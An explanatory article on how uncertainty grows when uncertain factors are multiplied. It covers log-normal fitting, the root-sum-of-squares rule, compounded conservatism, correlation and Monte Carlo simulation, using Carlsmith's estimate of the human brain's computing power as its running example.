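# Uncertainty in estimates made by multiplying, with the brain's computing power as the main case

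## What is a multiplied estimate, and why measure its uncertainty in factors?

A multiplied estimate is a figure that someone reaches by splitting an unknown quantity into factors, putting a number on each factor and multiplying the numbers together. The computing power of the human brain is a well-known case. In its simplest form the estimate is:

number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOPs per spike

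A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and a spike is the brief electrical pulse that sets off such a signal. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second, a common measure of chip speed.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put a range on each factor. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. One FLOP might capture a spike's effect if all that matters is that the spike adds a certain amount to the receiving cell's voltage; 100 FLOPs would leave room for complications. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the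 high values gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much.

Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. We can call this amount brain compute, and it may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's central value of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a stricter requirement, matching the brain's competence "in a brain-like way".

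Forecasters wanted to estimate the brain's computing power so that they could compare machines with it. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early writers on the future of AI, tried to predict when available computers would equal the brain's hardware. The usual objection is that hardware is useless without software, but in machine learning the software comes from training, which means running a system many times. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, played about 5 million games in training. Forecasters therefore used the computation needed to run a brain-sized system to estimate the computation needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises, combined brain estimates with assumptions about algorithms, hardware prices and spending.

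More recent models still use the number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, needs an estimate of how much computation the hardest tasks to automate require. It starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and raises this to 10²⁴ FLOP on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. It then allows for uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction.

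### Why "times or divided by" works better than "plus or minus"

Suppose the best guess for the brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the truth could easily be ten times higher or ten times lower. The range then runs from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Its upper end is 9 × 10¹⁵ above the best guess, but its lower end is only 0.9 × 10¹⁵ below. A symmetrical "plus or minus" wide enough to reach the upper end would also include negative amounts of computing power.

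The same thing happens with ordinary laboratory data. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, collected published examples from many sciences, including insulin concentrations in rats that the original paper gave as 296 ± 172 picomolar. The second number is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. On a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average. Here that range runs from −48 to 640, and 4% of the rats would have negative insulin concentrations, which is impossible. Limpert and Stahel instead describe the data as 256 "times-divide" 1.71. Multiplying and dividing 256 by 1.71 twice gives a 95% range of 87 to 753, which is entirely positive.

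Measuring uncertainty in factors suits only some quantities. *Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025), a guide for pharmacologists, lists four properties of quantities that might be suitable: negative values are impossible, zero means none of the thing (or a limit that values only approach), changing units takes only multiplication or division, and it makes sense to call one value twice another. Brain compute and each of its three factors have all four properties, while temperature in Celsius has none.

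Equal factors are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 is raised to get that number, so the logarithm of 10¹⁵ is 15. Doubling 10 adds 10 and halving it subtracts 5, but on the log scale both steps are about 0.30. One unit on that scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is therefore four orders of magnitude wide, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, because log(a × b) = log a + log b, which makes the uncertainty of a product much easier to work out.

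### What a range means

A range is of little use without a probability that it contains the truth. Forecasters commonly use the 90% interval, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The truth has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile and a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th. The 50th percentile is the median, which the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. On a bell curve, the mean and the median are equal. When the high values stretch out further than the low ones, the mean is larger, as with the insulin data, where the mean is 296 and the estimated median is 256.

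Insulin varies from rat to rat, and the distribution describes that variation. But Carlsmith treats human brains as roughly alike at this level of precision, so a distribution for brain compute describes a person's beliefs about a single unknown number. Its probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief. Two people with the same evidence can hold different credences, and no survey of brains would show directly which of them was right.

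Calculations with several uncertain factors often assume independence as well. Two factors are independent if learning the value of one would not change a person's credences about the other. This assumption may not hold for the brain. Spikes use energy and the brain's supply is limited, so Carlsmith raises the possibility that a very high number of synapses per neuron is incompatible with a high firing rate. If so, learning that the synapse count was at the top of its range would be a reason to lower one's estimate of the firing rate.

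### The log-normal distribution

The standard way to write down "about this much, give or take a factor" is the log-normal distribution. A positive quantity X has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution. In symbols,

X = 10^(m + σZ)

where Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution has two parameters. The first, m, is the mean of the base-10 logarithm of X, and 10^m is the median of X itself. The second, σ, is the standard deviation of that logarithm: the log-scale standard deviation, in orders of magnitude. There is a chance of about 68% that X lies within a factor of 10^σ of its median. Statisticians call 10^σ the geometric standard deviation, and it is the 1.71 in the insulin example.

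A log-normal quantity is one whose logarithm is normally distributed, but as Motulsky and colleagues point out, people easily take the name to mean the logarithm of a normal quantity. The documentation of Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, contains this mistake in one sentence and the correct definition in the next. Another source of confusion is that many textbooks use natural logarithms, which give a log-scale standard deviation about 2.3 times as large as base-10 logarithms give for the same distribution.

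Log-normal distributions often arise when people multiply uncertain quantities. Slob's *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (1994) calls multiplicative models with log-normal uncertainties "ubiquitous in risk assessments".

Fitting one takes only a 90% interval. If the interval runs from a to b, then

median = √(a × b)

σ = log₁₀(b/a) / 3.29

The median is the geometric mean of the endpoints, √(a × b), because the logarithm of √(a × b) is midway between the logarithms of a and b. The divisor is 3.29 because the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are 3.29 standard deviations apart, 1.645 on each side of the centre. Squiggle uses this convention when a user enters two numbers with "to" between them, and the spreadsheet-like tool Guesstimate uses it for ranges marked as log-normal. For a 95% interval, the divisor is 3.92.

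Carlsmith gives a range of 1 to 100 for the FLOPs per spike. He does not call this a 90% interval, but if someone treats it as one, their median is √(1 × 100) = 10. The interval is two orders of magnitude wide, so σ = 2/3.29 = 0.61, and 10^0.61 is about 4. This person believes the number is "10, times or divided by 4", which means a 68% chance that it lies between 2.5 and 40 and about a 16% chance that it is higher than 40. The other two factors work in the same way.

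| Factor | Range, read as a 90% interval | Median | σ | Times or divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.30 | 2 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 to 100 | 10 | 0.61 | 4 |

The three medians multiply to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The recipe can go wrong if the interval is lopsided. Before fitting a log-normal, Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* recommends checking that the source's central value, if it gives one, is close to the geometric mean of the endpoints. The recipe can also go wrong if the range comes without a probability. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, "±1 order of magnitude". This could mean a 90% interval from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, in which case σ is 0.61. It could also mean a σ of 1, in which case the 90% interval is 3.29 orders of magnitude wide and its top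 is nearly 2,000 times its bottom.

*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) uses the geometric mean to estimate the population of Chile, which is around 18 million. One million seems much too low and 100 million much too high, so the middle value is 10 million. Splitting the problem into the number of regions (5 to 30) and the number of people in each (500,000 to 5 million) gives medians that multiply to about 19 million, which is much closer. One success proves little, particularly since the guess for the number of regions was too low and the guess for people per region too high, so the errors partly cancelled. But the example does show why people split estimates, which is that they often have a better feel for the parts than for the whole.

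### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the formula

The log-normal for FLOPs per spike gives a chance of only about 1 in 2,000 that a spike needs more than 1,000 FLOPs. Yet Kurzweil, in an upper-bound estimate from 2005, allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. A person could reasonably think it unlikely that a spike needs so many, but putting the chance at 1 in 2,000 is very confident. That confidence comes from the range of 1 to 100, which assumes a fairly simple picture of the synapse.

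There are two kinds of doubt about an estimate like this. The first, within-model uncertainty, is doubt about the values of the factors in a given formula, such as the average firing rate of neurons. Recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and several of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted used 1 to 10. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1, largely because Peter Lennie calculated in 2003, from the energy each spike uses, that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 per second. If the true average is 10, the top of the estimate should be ten times higher. Better measurements could settle the firing rate without changing the formula.

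Between-model uncertainty is doubt about which formula is right. Carlsmith's formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes. The two counts differ by three or four orders of magnitude, even before including the number of FLOPs per update. The firing rate does not appear in the second formula, so measuring it more precisely would not help settle which formula to use. Carlsmith thinks that idle synapses can probably be left out, but accepts that the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude if this is wrong.

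*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* attributes the spread of published figures, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, to this second kind of doubt. There is no canonical answer to how much computation a brain does, and the total climbs by orders of magnitude as one counts more of the biology. But the spread of published estimates can also leave this doubt out. Carlsmith lists about nine estimates, from 1989 to 2017, that all multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. They run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second and differ mainly in the numbers used for those inputs. Carlsmith writes that "if the basic approach is wrong, none of them are a good guide". Someone who fitted a log-normal to these estimates would get a σ that reflects disagreement about synapse counts and firing rates, but almost none of the doubt about whether to count spikes at all.

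## How does uncertainty grow when uncertain factors are multiplied?

Carlsmith's three low values multiply to 10¹³ FLOP/s and his three high values to 10¹⁷, a range of four orders of magnitude. If each input range is a 90% interval and the factors are independent, this range is too wide to be a 90% interval for the product. When one factor is near the top of its range, the others will usually be nearer the middle or the bottom, so the errors partly cancel.

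Logarithms make it possible to calculate how much they cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the problem is to find how far a sum is likely to be from its central value. Suppose that the logarithm of one factor is off by a and the logarithm of another is off by b, where either error can be positive or negative. Their sum is off by a + b, and

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

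The average of a², weighted by the probability of each possible error, is the variance of the first logarithm, which is the square of its standard deviation. The average of b² is the variance of the second. If the factors are independent, 2ab averages to zero, because a positive error in one logarithm is no reason to expect a positive error in the other. The variances therefore add. For three independent factors,

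σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²

where σ is the log-scale standard deviation of the product. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29σ wide, so the widths of the intervals, in orders of magnitude, combine in the same way:

W = √(W₁² + W₂² + W₃²)

This is the root-sum-of-squares rule. The formula for σ works for independent factors with any distribution, provided their logarithms have finite variances. The formula for W also requires each factor to be log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

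When Slob published formulas for this case in 1994, risk analysts usually relied on computer simulation. Slob pointed out that a desk calculator is enough if the model only multiplies log-normal factors. The rule also covers division, since dividing by a factor subtracts its logarithm and leaves the size of the error unchanged. Squaring a factor doubles the width of the interval, whereas multiplying it by an independent factor of the same width makes the interval only 1.4 times as wide.

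When n independent factors have intervals of equal width in orders of magnitude, the width of the product's interval grows with √n. Four factors that are each uncertain by one order of magnitude therefore give a product that is uncertain by two. The same calculation shows when splitting an estimate into parts is worthwhile. In the earlier example of Chile's population, the direct guess ran from 1 million to 100 million, a width of 2 orders of magnitude. The number of regions (5 to 30) had a width of 0.78, and the population per region (500,000 to 5 million) had a width of 1. If all of these are 90% intervals and the two parts are independent, splitting narrows the width from 2 to √(0.78² + 1²) = 1.27. If each part had been as uncertain as the direct guess, splitting would have widened it to 2.83.

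### The three-factor calculation for the brain

Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses is one order of magnitude wide, as is his range for spikes per second, and his range for FLOPs per spike is two. The width for brain compute is therefore

W = √(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6 ≈ 2.45

The median is still 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the 90% interval runs from about 6 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The top of this interval is about 280 times the bottom, compared with 10,000 times when the endpoints are multiplied. The log-scale standard deviation is 2.45/3.29 = 0.74, so the result can be written as 10¹⁵, times or divided by 5.6 for one standard deviation.

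The width of the product's 90% interval depends on the probability a reader assigns to Carlsmith's ranges. It is 3.1 orders of magnitude if the ranges are 80% intervals and 2.1 if they are 95% intervals. All of these figures cover only within-model uncertainty.

### Which factor contributes the most

Because variances add, each factor contributes a definite share of the total variance. For bell curves, each share is proportional to the square of the curve's width.

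| Factor | Width | Width squared | Share of variance | Width of product for someone who knew this factor exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.24 |
| Spikes per second | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.24 |
| FLOPs per spike | 2 | 4 | 4/6 | 1.41 |

The range for FLOPs per spike is twice as wide as the range for either of the other factors, so it contributes four times as much variance. Learning the exact number of synapses and the exact firing rate would narrow the interval for brain compute only from 2.45 orders of magnitude to 2. Halving the width of the range for FLOPs per spike, from two orders of magnitude to one, would narrow it to 1.73. For this estimate, research into what a synapse computes may therefore be more useful than better counts of synapses or spikes.

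Much of the range for FLOPs per spike comes from disagreement about whether a model needs to include how the current at a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The simplest model of a synapse needs one FLOP per spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, allowed 40 FLOPs for the current's time course and at least 10 more for learning. Two of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could probably leave out the time course or summarise it with little computation. Settling that question would help decide between about 1 and about 40 FLOPs, a gap of 1.6 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 covers Sarpeshkar's figure with some room for other complications, such as the randomness with which synapses release their chemical signals.

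A share of the variance doesn't indicate how difficult or expensive the research would be. It also describes only the width of an interval, not its position. Using 1 to 10 spikes per second, as several of Carlsmith's experts did, would leave the shares and the width of 2.45 unchanged but make the whole interval for brain compute ten times higher. Carlsmith also cites a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which would widen the interval only slightly, to 2.59, and raise the median by about 40%.

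The shares are meaningful only if each range describes doubt about a single number. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) develops formulas that separate such doubt from real differences between individuals and give each factor's contribution to both. The paper applies these formulas to the cancer risk from radon in drinking water. People drink different amounts of water, and no research would change that, but better data could reduce the uncertainty about the risk from swallowing a given amount of radon.

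Confusing variation among neurons with uncertainty about their average would distort the brain estimate. The recorded rates of 0.01 to 10 spikes per second are for individual neurons, but the formula uses their average. If someone entered that range as a 90% interval for the average, its width would be 3 orders of magnitude and the product's would be 3.74. The firing rate would then appear to account for nearly two-thirds of the variance, mostly because neurons differ from one another. The average is still hard to measure, since electrodes tend to miss quiet cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that at least 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

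### Why multiplied worst cases overshoot

Risk analysts met the problem of multiplying endpoints in safety work. A cautious analyst might use high values for how polluted the water is, how much of it people drink and how toxic the pollutant is. The product is then a far more conservative estimate than any of its inputs. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety". If the inputs are independent and each is at some upper percentile, the product is at a higher percentile. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen.

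If each factor is log-normal, the 95th percentile of its logarithm is 1.645σ above the median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a value whose logarithm is 1.645 × (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) above the median of the product's logarithm, but the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²). For the brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is therefore 1.645 × 4/2.45 = 2.69 standard deviations above the median. This is the 99.6th percentile, so the true value has about a 1 in 280 chance of being higher. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ contains about 99.3% of the probability rather than 90%.

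The chance that all three factors exceed their 95th percentiles together is 1 in 8,000. The product is more likely than that to exceed 10¹⁷, because it can also do so when one factor is far above its range and the others are only moderately high.

The overshoot grows quickly with the number of factors. If they are independent, log-normal and equally uncertain, and someone sets every one of them to its 95th percentile, the results are:

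| Number of factors | Chance that the true product is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways of measuring the effect. The first is the multiplied value's actual percentile, which is 99.6 for the brain. The second is the ratio of the multiplied value to the true value at the intended percentile, which for the brain is 10¹⁷ divided by 1.7 × 10¹⁶, or about 6. Someone who relied on the 10¹⁷ figure to be 95% sure of matching the brain would buy about six times as much hardware as they needed.

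Cullen examined five published simulation studies and simple products of log-normals, and found that conservatism compounds greatly in some cases and much less in others, partly because the effect depends on how evenly the uncertainty is spread among the factors. If two factors had widths of 0.1 and the third had a width of 2, multiplying the 95th percentiles would give roughly the 96th percentile of the product, because almost all the uncertainty would come from one factor.

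In regulation, this can affect how much a clean-up costs. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, an article about the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, argues that the Environmental Protection Agency first decided what level of risk was acceptable and then issued guidelines that led to far more protection than that level required. Choosing a cautious value can be sensible, but an analyst who does so for every factor no longer knows how cautious the result is.

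### The exact variance, and where the usual approximation fails

Many sources report a mean and an ordinary standard deviation instead of a range of factors. The variance of a product then has an exact formula, which the statistician Leo Goodman discussed in 1960 in *On the Exact Variance of Products*. If X and Y are independent, with means μ and variances V, then

Var(XY) = μ_X² V_Y + μ_Y² V_X + V_X V_Y

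The formula follows from two facts. The average of X² is V_X + μ_X², and for independent factors the average of X²Y² is the average of X² times the average of Y². Subtracting the square of the product's mean leaves the three terms above.

For more than two factors, it is easier to use relative errors. Let c be a factor's standard deviation divided by its mean, and let C be the same ratio for the product. With three independent factors,

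1 + C² = (1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)(1 + c₃²)

Scientists commonly combine measurement errors with the approximation C² ≈ c₁² + c₂² + c₃², which leaves out every term where one error multiplies another. For three measurements that each have a 10% error, it gives 17.3% and the exact formula gives 17.4%, a negligible difference.

The brain's factors are far too uncertain for this approximation to be accurate. Log-normals fitted to Carlsmith's ranges have relative errors of 0.80 for the synapse count, 0.80 for the firing rate and 2.5 for FLOPs per spike. The approximation gives a standard deviation of 2.7 times the mean for the product, but the exact figure is 4.2 times.

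Even the exact figure doesn't help find a 90% interval, because the mean minus one standard deviation is already negative. The sum of squares on the log scale looks almost the same as the laboratory approximation, but it omits no terms, however large the errors are.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the algebra with repeated random draws. For the brain estimate, the steps are:

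1. Choose a distribution for each factor. For the synapse count, this could be a log-normal with a median of 10^14.5 and a σ of 0.304.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution. To do so for the synapse count, draw Z from a standard bell curve and calculate 10^(14.5 + 0.304Z).
3. Multiply the three values and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 100,000, with new draws each time.
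5. Sort the results. The 5,000th is the estimate of the 5th percentile, the 50,000th of the median and the 95,000th of the 95th percentile.

Suppose the first three values of Z are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8. They give 4.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.14 spikes per second and 31 FLOPs per spike, which multiply to 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The low firing rate partly offsets the other two factors. Over many draws, this offsetting produces the 2.45 given by the root-sum-of-squares rule.

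The results vary a little from run to run. The estimate of the 95th percentile is typically off by about 12% with 1,000 draws and about 1% with 100,000. More draws reduce this sampling error but don't correct an input range that was wrong.

A desk calculator is enough for multiplying three log-normals, but simulation is useful because any step can be changed. For example, if Carlsmith's ranges are treated as hard limits, with every value between them equally likely on the log scale, only the distributions in step 1 need to change. The 90% interval is then 2.31 orders of magnitude wide, close to the 2.45 for log-normals, although the product can no longer exceed 10¹⁷.

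Monte Carlo simulation can also be used when the formula is not a simple product. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, describes how NASA's analysts estimate the chance that a component fails during a mission. If the component fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it fails before time T is 1 − e^(−λT). The analysts give λ a log-normal distribution and use simulation to find the distribution of the failure probability.

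Carlsmith's full formula adds other amounts to the product of the three factors, which covers only what happens at the synapses. These amounts are for learning, other kinds of signalling and firing decisions, the process by which a neuron spikes or stays silent in response to its inputs. Simulating a neuron takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s with a simple "integrate-and-fire" model, and about a million with the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model. With 10¹¹ neurons, firing decisions would take between 5 × 10¹⁴ and about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

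The figures for synapses and firing decisions are added, so a low figure for synapses cannot cancel a high one for firing decisions. If integrate-and-fire models are the simplest that would be adequate, the total is at least 5 × 10¹⁴, about eight times the lower end of the three-factor interval. The root-sum-of-squares rule does not apply to this total, but a simulation can handle it with one extra line in step 3.

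### When the factors are not independent

If the factors are not independent, the 2ab term no longer averages to zero. Its average is twice the covariance of the two logarithms. Dividing a covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that if one factor is higher than expected, the other probably is too. The variance of the product's logarithm becomes

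σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃

The same formula works for interval widths if the logarithms follow a joint bell curve. If every pair of the brain's factors has a correlation of 0.5, the squared widths still contribute 6, and the correlations add 2 × 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2) = 5. The combined width is therefore √11, or about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

| Correlation | Width | 90% interval, FLOP/s |
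|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 6.0 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.5 between all factors | 3.32 | 2.2 × 10¹³ to 4.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 between all factors | 4 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| −0.5 between synapse count and firing rate only | 2.24 | 7.6 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The median is 10¹⁵ in every row. With full correlation, the factors all reach their 95th percentiles together, so multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives the correct 90% interval. Anyone who calculates a 90% interval this way is in effect assuming that a high value of one factor never offsets a low value of another.

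Positive correlation often comes from a shared source of error. For example, a person might suspect that neuroscientists have overlooked much of what goes on in the brain. If so, there may be more synapses, more spikes and more computation per spike than usually estimated, so the person should treat the three factors as positively correlated.

A simulation can include correlation if step 2 is changed. To give two factors a correlation of ρ, the analyst draws Z₁ and Z₂ independently, uses Z₁ for the first factor and uses ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) Z₂ for the second. Analysts have to remember to add correlation themselves. Dakota, an uncertainty-analysis package from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, treats variables as uncorrelated unless the user enters a table of correlations.

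### Why the brain's energy supply links two of the factors

The argument for a negative correlation between synapse count and firing rate rests on the energy each spike uses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, started from measurements of the human cortex's glucose use. About half of the resulting energy drives the pumps that keep sodium and potassium ions in balance, and most of that half maintains the balance in cells at rest. This leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per minute for spikes. Restoring the balance after one spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, so the supply is enough for the cortex's 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons to average 0.16 spikes per second each.

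Most of the energy needed for a spike is used at the synapses, where the signal passes to other cells. Lennie assumed that each neuron makes 17,500 synapses and that half of them fail to respond to any given spike. On these assumptions, the synapses use 61% of the energy: 52% for the currents they set off in the receiving cells, and 9% for releasing and recycling their chemical signals. Most of the rest is used to carry the spike along the axon, the fibre that leads away from the cell.

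If each neuron had twice as many synapses, while the energy supply and all other energy requirements stayed the same, each spike would use 61% more energy. The firing rate that the supply could sustain would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 spikes per second. The number of spikes arriving at synapses, which the brain estimate uses, would therefore rise by only 24% instead of doubling.

Near Lennie's central figures, 1% more synapses means about 0.6% fewer spikes per second. If someone is equally uncertain about both factors and expects them to follow this relationship, the correlation between their logarithms is roughly −0.6. They may also have evidence about firing rates that doesn't depend on energy, such as electrode recordings, which would weaken the correlation. A correlation of −0.5 is therefore plausible, but it narrows the interval for brain compute only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.24 orders of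 magnitude.

Uncertainty about the energy supply weakens the link further. Lennie took the pumps' share of the cortex's energy to be 50%, which gives a rate of 0.16 spikes per second, but published values run from 40% to 60%. At 60% the energy supports 0.30 spikes per second, and at 40% only 0.02. The effect is large because spikes use the small amount of energy left over after resting cells are supplied, and a modest drop in the total can remove most of it. Lennie concluded that no single source of error would have a large effect on the rate. That is fair for showing that the rate is low, but a fall from 0.16 to 0.02 reduces a multiplied estimate by a factor of eight. Choosing extreme values that all reduce the energy needed for spikes or increase the energy available raised the rate to 0.94, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

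Carlsmith did not work out the correlation. According to the endnotes Open Philanthropy published with his report, the idea came from the researcher Carl Shulman, and Carlsmith had not investigated it.

Some data on developing brains appear to conflict with the negative correlation between synapse count and firing rate. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, combined measurements of synapse density and glucose use in rats, cats, monkeys and humans with a model of the brain's energy use. The firing rate that best fitted the data rose with synapse density in some regions and did not depend on it in others. But the energy supply was not fixed in these animals. In the visual cortex of growing cats, synapse density rose as much as 18-fold and glucose use about fourfold. Lennie's argument is about an adult brain whose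 total energy use has already been measured, so a higher synapse count must leave less energy for other uses. Karbowski's results are a reason not to treat the negative correlation as a general law of biology, but the case for it in this estimate still holds.

### When nobody knows the dependence

If the correlation between two factors is unknown, trying every value from −1 to 1 and reporting the widest result can miss part of the range. Ferson and Hajagos (2006) warn of this in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models*, because two factors can depend on each other in ways that a single correlation does not describe.

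For example, the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second is the synapse count times the firing rate. Multiplying the upper endpoints of these two factors gives 10¹⁵. The chance that the true number is higher is 1% if the factors are independent and 5% if their correlation is 1, and 5% is the maximum for any correlation on a joint bell curve.

But the chance of the product exceeding 10¹⁵ would be 10%, twice the highest figure that varying the correlation would produce, if the synapse count and firing rate were always in their top tenths together and, within that tenth, one fell as the other rose. The very highest synapse counts would then come with the lowest of the high firing rates. Whenever both factors were in their top tenths, one would be far enough above its 95th percentile to make up for the other being below, so the product would exceed 10¹⁵ every time.

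Such a pattern may be unlikely in a real brain, but it is the worst possible case, so 10% is a firm upper limit. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for calculating such limits when an analyst knows the distribution of each factor but little or nothing about how the factors are related.

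The product can exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if at least one of the three factors exceeds the top of its range. Each factor has a 5% chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one does is at most 15%, however the factors depend on one another. By the same reasoning, the chance that the product falls below 10¹³ is also at most 15%. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ therefore contains at least 70% of the probability, compared with 90% if the factors are fully correlated and about 99.3% if they are independent.

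If the three ranges are hard limits instead of 90% intervals, the product is certain to lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, whether or not the factors are independent. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, point out that ordinary interval arithmetic assumes only that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another. Independence is a much stronger assumption because it also fixes how often each combination occurs. The interval of 2.45 orders of magnitude depends on that assumption.

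## When does a product of uncertain factors follow a log-normal distribution?

The 90% interval of 2.45 orders of magnitude for brain compute is based on the assumption that each of the three factors is log-normal. If the factors are also independent, their product is exactly log-normal, because its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and a sum of independent quantities that each follow a bell curve also follows a bell curve. This holds for any number of factors, and for correlated factors if their logarithms follow a joint bell curve.

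A product can be approximately log-normal even if none of its factors is. The central limit theorem states that the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed. The quantities need finite variances, and no single one may account for much of the total variance. Applying the theorem to logarithms gives the multiplicative central limit theorem. Let P be the product of n independent positive factors, and let mᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of factor i. As n grows, the distribution of

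(log P − (m₁ + … + mₙ)) / √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

approaches a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the proof in five words, "Take logs and use CLT". One of its examples is a pollutant that goes through successive dilutions, each of which multiplies the concentration by some fraction.

*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* uses this theorem to explain why order-of-magnitude estimates work so well. But the theorem is about products of many factors, and Carlsmith's estimate has three.

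A log-normal distribution does not reliably show that a quantity was produced by multiplication. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, discuss electric currents that leak through a very thin insulating layer. The current depends exponentially on the layer's thickness, so small bell-curve variations in thickness are enough to make the current log-normal. *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* (2013) describes another case, in which the log-normal distribution comes from an additive process.

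### Few factors, or one that dominates

A simple test case is the log-uniform distribution, in which every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely and values outside it are impossible. On the log scale, this distribution is flat, the product of two such factors of equal width is a triangle, and the product of three is a smooth hump that looks much like a bell curve.

Excess kurtosis measures how far the tails still differ. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0, and a negative value usually means thinner tails. A flat distribution of width w has a variance of w²/12 and an average fourth power of w⁴/80. Its fourth cumulant, which is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance, is therefore −w⁴/120. Fourth cumulants add for independent quantities, just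 as variances do. For three log-uniform factors, the excess kurtosis of the product's logarithm is

−1.2 × (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴) / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)²

| Widths of the factors, in orders of magnitude | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One factor of any width | −1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.4 |
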